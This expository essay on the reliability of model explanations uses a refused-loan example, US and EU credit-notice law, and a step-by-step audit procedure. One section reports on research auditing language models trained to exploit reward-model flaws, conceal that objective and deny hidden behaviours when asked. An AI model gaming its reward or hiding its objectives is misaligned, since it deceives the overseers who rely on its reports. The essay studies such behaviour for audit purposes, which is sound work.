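Asking a model for more reasoning can make its explanations look better without making them more accurate. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to edit a text so that they would classify it differently. Larger models succeeded more often. When a model first had to name the key evidence, its edits were smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked, but changed its classification less often.

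Researchers can check a model's self-report against a known answer if they planted the mechanism it describes. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a language model to choose products for fictional characters, each with hidden preferences, but didn't train it to describe those preferences. At an early stage, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted preferences, but the preferences it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. A model that can follow a rule therefore can't necessarily report it. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

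They also used attribution patching to compare the components behind the models' choices with those behind their reports. In 32 pairs of models, the average similarity between the two sets of components was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. This comparison could become a way to check a report without relying on its content. But the accurate reporters were all built on the later stage of training and the inaccurate ones on the earlier stage, so the gap in similarity may partly reflect other differences between the two groups.

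### What a clear question leaves unresolved

Stating the question removes all of the conflict over "noir" and much of the apparent conflict over the false number in the summary. Which question to ask still depends on the purpose of the explanation, according to Nguyen.

The contract's five parts also leave out the baseline and the attribution method. Changing only the baseline can greatly change an Integrated Gradients map, as it did in the experiments with planted shortcuts. Two analysts could therefore agree on all five parts and still publish different maps. One of the maps could also be numerically wrong, as the completeness errors on OLMoE show. A contract should specify the baseline and the attribution method, and include an estimate of the error.

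Even a fully specified map explains only the answer the model happened to write. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) sampled 500 answers to each of 300 questions and found that answers with similar meanings could have quite different attributions. Explaining one wording of a false claim may therefore not be enough to show why the model tends to make that claim.

Self-explanations are harder to reconcile because they can include false claims about the model's behaviour. A model may write that a certain edit would change its answer when the edit doesn't, and that claim is false whatever the explanation is meant to measure. An investigator should treat such an explanation as a prediction and test it by running the model on the edited input.

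## A refused loan and the auditor who must name the reason

A bank scores loan applicants with a simple formula:

score = income − debt

Income and debts are in thousands of dollars. The bank approves everyone who scores at least 20. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 30 scores 10, so the bank refuses the loan and has to say why.

Anyone can read this model, and the explanation methods hardly disagree about it. Given the same baseline, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all multiply a feature's weight by the distance between its value and the baseline. But the main reason for the refusal depends on which baseline the bank picks. If the baseline is the bank's average applicant, with an income of 50 and debts of 28, income scores −10 and debt −2, so income is the main reason. If it is the average approved applicant, with an income of 52 and debts of 12, income scores −12 and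 debt −18, so debt is the main reason.

Both lists are correct, and both satisfy completeness. One accounts for the 12 points between this applicant and the average applicant, who scores 22, and the other for the 30 points between this applicant and the average approved applicant, who scores 40. The auditor can't tell from the model whether the bank named the right reason, because that depends on what the explanation is for, which the law partly settles.

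### US law on refusal notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to explain refusals. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) examination manual, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), the lender must notify the applicant in writing within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give the specific principal reason or tell the applicant how to request it. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason, so the bank can't just write that the applicant needed 20 points and got 10.

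The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The notice needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

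The commentary describes two acceptable methods for selecting the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, taken over either all applicants or only those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give results substantially similar to either of these.

When a score adds up points for separate factors, this is the same calculation as SHAP with the chosen group as the baseline. The two permitted groups can give opposite answers. Suppose the applicants who just passed at this bank have an average income of 41 and an average debt of 20. The last two columns of the table show the applicant's score if the bank replaces only their income, or only their debt, with the group's average.

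| Comparison group | Income, debt | Score for income | Score for debt | New income only | New debt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50, 28 | −10 | −2 | 20, approved | 12, refused |
| Applicants who just passed | 41, 20 | −1 | −10 | 11, refused | 20, approved |
| All approved applicants | 52, 12 | −12 | −18 | 22, approved | 28, approved |

Rerunning the model settled earlier conflicts about what a change to the input would do, but here it supports both answers. This person would have got the loan with the average applicant's income, but not with the average applicant's debts. They would also have got it with the debts of the group that just passed, but not with that group's income. The bank could defend using the average of all approved applicants as the baseline, which the commentary doesn't mention, because it also puts debt first.

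If the model uses only two factors, the bank can avoid the problem by listing both. It can't do that with forty factors, so the choice of baseline can determine which four the applicant is told about.

The commentary also assumes that each factor has its own points. In a neural network or a large set of decision trees, factors interact, and none has points of its own until a method such as SHAP divides the output among them. The lender then has to choose a method as well as a comparison group, and the commentary doesn't say how to judge "substantially similar" in that case.

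In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders not to use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). A second circular, on the proper use of the CFPB's sample forms, followed in 2023. The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (Federal Register, 2025). It said the withdrawal was not necessarily final, and that it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn on 2 April 2026.

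A trade column by Liput (2026), *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that a new circular in May 2026 restored much the same guidance. Lenders should confirm this with the CFPB before relying on it. Regulation B itself requires them to give specific and accurate reasons, with or without the circular. The CFPB amended the regulation in April 2026, but its manual describes changes to other parts, such as the removal of liability for rules that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate.

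States can add their own requirements. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 Colorado banks must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes. This applicant would see the figures 40 and 30 and could dispute them, but the data alone wouldn't show which figure mattered more.

### European law

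On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that a company that scores someone automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed an Austrian customer and then failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) requires.

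Under paragraph 59 of the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty to explain, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. The information must also concern the individual case, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that the court suggested, as one suitable approach, telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

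That suggestion leads to a different kind of explanation than the US commentary does, because it uses only the pass mark and not an average applicant. The bank could truthfully tell this applicant that an income of 50 would have been enough, or debts of 20, or an income of 45 with debts of 25. It still has to choose which of these to mention.

According to Mondaq, the customer had received a different result from the one the company's actual profiling produced, and the court treated the discrepancy as part of what the company had to explain. A lender that explains a simplified stand-in for its model would struggle to meet this standard if the stand-in and the real model gave different results.

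Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including most that assess creditworthiness. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same classification, so it is uncertain when a refused applicant can first rely on it.

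Neither Article 86 nor the court's ruling specifies an explanation method. Of these European and US rules, only the commentary on Regulation B describes how to select reasons, and it leaves the choice of method to the lender.

### How a lender can exploit the choice

Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that a lender with several defensible explanations can pick the one that suits it. The company that explains a decision usually controls the model, the method and the baseline, and its interests may conflict with those of the person it refused. For example, a bank that sells debt advice would gain from naming debt as the reason, and the applicant couldn't disprove it because it is true.

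The same freedom exists with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) compared 12 methods on 40 datasets and two types of model, producing more than 192,000 explanations, and found "alarmingly high" disagreement between the methods. When several explanations were available, someone acting in bad faith could choose among them both to include features they wanted to mention and to exclude features they wanted to hide.

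Suppose the bank's formula also subtracts 10 points from anyone who lives in certain postcodes. An applicant from one of them, with an income of 50 and debts of 30, scores 10 and is 10 points short. Any one of these changes would be enough: an income of 60, debts of 20, or a different postcode. If the bank mentions only income and debt, every statement in its letter is true, but the applicant never learns about the postcode rule. Under Regulation B the bank may not leave out a principal reason, but an auditor who sees only the letter can't tell that it did.

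A lender can also manipulate the model itself. LIME and KernelSHAP run a model on artificial records, many of which describe people who could not exist. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues showing that a model can discriminate against real applicants but not on these artificial records. The explanations then reveal no discrimination because the method mostly tested the model on artificial records, so they are misleading about real decisions even though the software ran correctly.

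One defence is to run the methods only on realistic records. As Sarpong and Commey note, that usually requires a second model to generate the records, and someone has to validate that model too. It is simpler for an auditor with access to the bank's files to compare past decisions on applicants with similar finances but different postcodes, since the discrimination has to appear in decisions about real people. The auditor should also run the supplied model on past applications to check that it reproduces the recorded decisions, because the bank might have supplied a different model from the one it uses.

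Gradient methods are also vulnerable to attacks, summarised by Sarpong and Commey, that change an input very slightly so that the prediction stays almost the same but the attribution changes completely. The function max(x₁, x₂) shows why this is possible. Its output is 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. Near a boundary like this, rounding an applicant's income could change the stated reason. An auditor can check for this problem by repeating the explanation with slightly altered figures.

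Some evidence suggests that explanation tools can work in lending when people use them honestly. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, tested commercial and open-source tools on credit models of varying complexity in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). Some tools reliably identified features that drove the models' refusals, even for complex models, but no tool did best throughout. Such tests support choosing a tool for a particular model, but they can't show that a lender who picks its explanation after seeing the results has picked fairly.

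### Finding behaviour that someone has hidden

Researchers have tested whether auditors can discover a behaviour deliberately hidden in a language model when nobody tells them what to look for. Auditors of credit scores face a similar problem.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the reward models that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not identify it.

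The successful teams used several tools, including searches of the training data, tests of the model's behaviour, and sparse autoencoders. The study is strong evidence that access matters, but with four teams and several tools in use at once, it can't show how much each tool contributed.

*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools more systematically, using 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and don't admit to it when asked. The researchers gave an AI agent different sets of tools and counted how often it found the behaviour. The agent did best with tools that only query the model, especially ones that use other models to generate varied prompts. Tools that examine the network's internals sometimes helped, but several that produced useful evidence in separate tests didn't make the agent more successful. How hard the behaviour was to find also depended on how the researchers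 had planted it.

The two results are compatible. Having the weights and training data gave the human teams more ways to find a clue, while the agent often couldn't make good use of the clues from internal tools. For the loan auditor, both results are reasons to ask for the model and its training data, then test many varied applications instead of relying on one attribution. A credit model with a few dozen input columns is also much easier to search than a language model, because the auditor can vary every column.

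### Should the bank use a model people can read?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that decisions like these shouldn't rely on complex models that need explaining. Her argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) starts from a point Jacovi and Goldberg also make, that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs. The person affected can't tell whether the explanation is wrong in their case.

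Rudin also disputes that complex models are usually necessary. When the data consist of meaningful columns, as in a loan file, a carefully built simple model is often about as accurate. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three short rules that uses age, sex and prior offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and it did about as well as COMPAS.

Defenders of complex models reply that simple ones can be less accurate. The earlier comparison across 24 datasets gives them some support, since XGBoost was on average 3.5 percentage points more accurate than logistic regression. If a lender with 100,000 applicants had the same gap, the simpler model would get about 3,500 more cases wrong, and some of those would be people refused loans they could have repaid. But logistic regression is an ordinary linear model, and Rudin's claim also covers better interpretable models, such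 as short rule lists and sums of one-feature curves, so the gap could be smaller.

Another reply is that an incomplete explanation can still answer its question correctly. If a bank reruns a neural network with debts of 20 instead of 30 and the network approves the loan, then it is true that lower debts would have been enough, even if that statement doesn't match the network's behavior everywhere. This reply works for specific statements about what would have changed the result, but a selection of such statements can still mislead an applicant.

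Rudin's proposal to use readable models only partly resolves the case of the refused loan. Income minus debt is a very readable model, yet the bank could still name either factor as the reason. But anyone who has the formula can reproduce both lists, try a different comparison, and see that no postcode rule exists. They know what the bank computed, so the only open question is which comparison to report.

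Rudin also proposes a weaker rule, requiring organisations that deploy a complex model to report how accurate the best interpretable alternative would be. This is reasonable for loans, because the lender has the data to make the comparison, and without that comparison an auditor can't tell whether the extra complexity benefits anyone.

### The auditor's procedure

Suppose the auditor has the bank's model, its records and the letter it sent. The 2026 protocol by Sarpong and Commey, described in the first section, covers the middle of the audit, where the auditor matches the outputs, features and baselines and then measures the approximation error. Before that, the auditor needs to decide what question to answer, and afterwards to test the model directly.

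The auditor should write down the question before running any method. In its 2023 circular, since withdrawn, the CFPB gave two purposes for refusal notices: they help prevent and identify discrimination, and they help applicants improve their credit or correct mistakes. To look for discrimination, the auditor needs to know every factor that can affect the score. An applicant who wants to improve needs to know what would have been enough to pass. For that purpose, people who narrowly passed are a better comparison than all applicants, many of whom the bank also refused, or all approved applicants, many of whom passed easily. The auditor therefore compares the applicant with those who narrowly passed, and expects debt to rank first.

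Next, the auditor checks that the explanations concern the same output. The bank has a score and a yes/no decision, and SHAP can explain either. When it explains the score, with the average approved applicant as the baseline, it gives income −12 and debt −18. When it explains the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, it gives each factor −0.5, because the average approved applicant would still pass with either this person's income or this person's debts, but not with both. One report could therefore rank debt first while another gives the two factors equal weight, even with the same baseline.

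The features have to match as well. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are correlated. This applicant has a debt of 30 and an income of 40, so the ratio is 0.75. If a method raises income to 50 but leaves the ratio at 0.75, it creates an impossible record, because the same debt would give a ratio of 0.6. The auditor should change such features together and treat them as one group in any comparison.

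The auditor then checks whether the estimates have converged. For a model that computes income minus debt, SHAP needs no sampling, because every order of adding the features gives the same result. For a complex model, the auditor would rerun the method with new random samples and more computation. The baseline can also be uncertain, even for a simple model. If it is the average of only 25 applicants who narrowly passed, and their incomes have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of their average income is 10/√25 = 2.

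This uncertainty matters only if it could change the order of the reasons. Since everyone in this group scores just over 20, a higher average income comes with higher average debts. If the true averages were 43 for income and 22 for debt, the applicant's income would contribute −3 and debt −8, so debt would still come first. If they were 46 and 25, the contributions would be −6 and −5, and income would come first. Those averages are two and a half standard errors from the estimates, so the auditor can be fairly confident in the order but should report the margin.

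The auditor next queries the model, because the impossibility theorem shows that some attributions can't reliably predict even the direction of a change. The auditor raises income in steps with debt fixed, then lowers debt in steps with income fixed. The decision reverses when income reaches 50 or debts fall to 20. The auditor also changes each other column in the file, including any that the bank says it doesn't use. If the score changes, that would expose a hidden factor such as the postcode, at least if that factor matters near this applicant's data.

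### Testing the method on a planted rule

The auditor can also test the chosen method on a copy of the model with a known rule, as researchers did with planted shortcuts in text and images. Suppose the copy ignores income and refuses everyone with debts above 25. This applicant has debts of 30, so debt alone is the correct explanation for the refusal.

Whether SHAP reveals the rule depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the average applicant, who has debts of 28, the copy would refuse that person too, so there is no difference in output to divide and income and debt both score 0. If the baseline is the group that just passed at the real bank, whose average debts are 20, the output falls from 1 to 0 and debt gets the full −1.

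Using all applicants as baselines, instead of one average person, also works. If 60% of applicants have debts of 25 or less, the average output across all applicants is 0.6, and debt gets a score of −0.6. The method failed with the average applicant as the baseline because an average person can fall on the same side of a cut-off as the person refused, even when most people don't.

This failure has legal consequences because, under the CFPB commentary, a lender that refuses someone because of an automatic-denial factor must disclose that specific factor. An auditor who suspects such a cut-off should therefore avoid using a single average applicant as the baseline. Failing the test is enough to reject that combination of method and baseline for this purpose, although passing wouldn't prove that the method finds every rule, since the test uses a simple one.

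### What to put in the report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that anyone who publishes an attribution should report. For the refused loan, the entries are short:

| Item | Entry for this loan |
|---|---|
| Model and output | income minus debt; the score before the bank applies the pass mark |
| Features and display | income and debt, in points, with their signs |
| Baseline | average of applicants who just passed, (41, 20) |
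| Meaning of an absent feature | the baseline value replaces it |
| Path or sampling | makes no difference for this formula |
| Properties | the scores sum to the gap of −11 |
| Approximation | exact scores; standard error of 2 for the group's average income |
| Sanity check | the scores change when the auditor changes the model's weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | replacing one figure changes the output by exactly that figure's score |
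| Known weaknesses | the main reason depends on the comparison group |

The sanity check matters more for complex models. It replaces a network's weights with random numbers and tests whether the attribution changes substantially. If the attribution stays much the same, it can't be describing what the network learned. An attribution that passes this check may still be wrong.

The faithfulness entry needs care because a measure can suit one kind of score and not another. Infidelity, one of the measures on the checklist, is the average squared gap between the change in output predicted from the scores and the actual change. If I is a small random change to the input and φ is the list of scores, the predicted change is I · φ. For the loan, the gradient (1, −1) predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is 0. SHAP's scores against the average applicant, (−10, −2), are also correct, but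 their infidelity is 0.01 × (11² + 1²) = 1.22 when the random changes have a standard deviation of 0.1.

The gap arises because this version of the measure treats scores as slopes, while SHAP's scores are contributions measured from a baseline. Sarpong and Commey's example of a completed checklist reports an infidelity of 0.012 for SHAP on a credit model, with random changes of the same size. That number alone doesn't show whether SHAP's reasons for a refusal are right. A better test for the loan is to replace each figure with its baseline value and compare the resulting change in the prediction with that figure's score, as the table does.

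The checklist has no entry for why the analyst chose the baseline or for results with other reasonable baselines, and an audit needs both. The auditor should report that debt ranks first when the applicant is compared with those who just passed, and that income ranks first when the comparison is with all applicants. Regulation B accepts both comparisons, so the auditor can't fault the bank for naming either factor first. The auditor can recommend that the letter list both factors and add that an income of 50 or debts of 20 would have been enough for approval.

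The auditor can't tell from one refusal whether the bank chose its comparison in good faith. The auditor should ask for the bank's written method, check that it predates the decision, and recalculate the reasons for a sample of other refusals. If the bank compared some refused applicants with all applicants and others with those who just passed, and had no rule for doing so, that is a finding against the bank even if every letter named a true reason.
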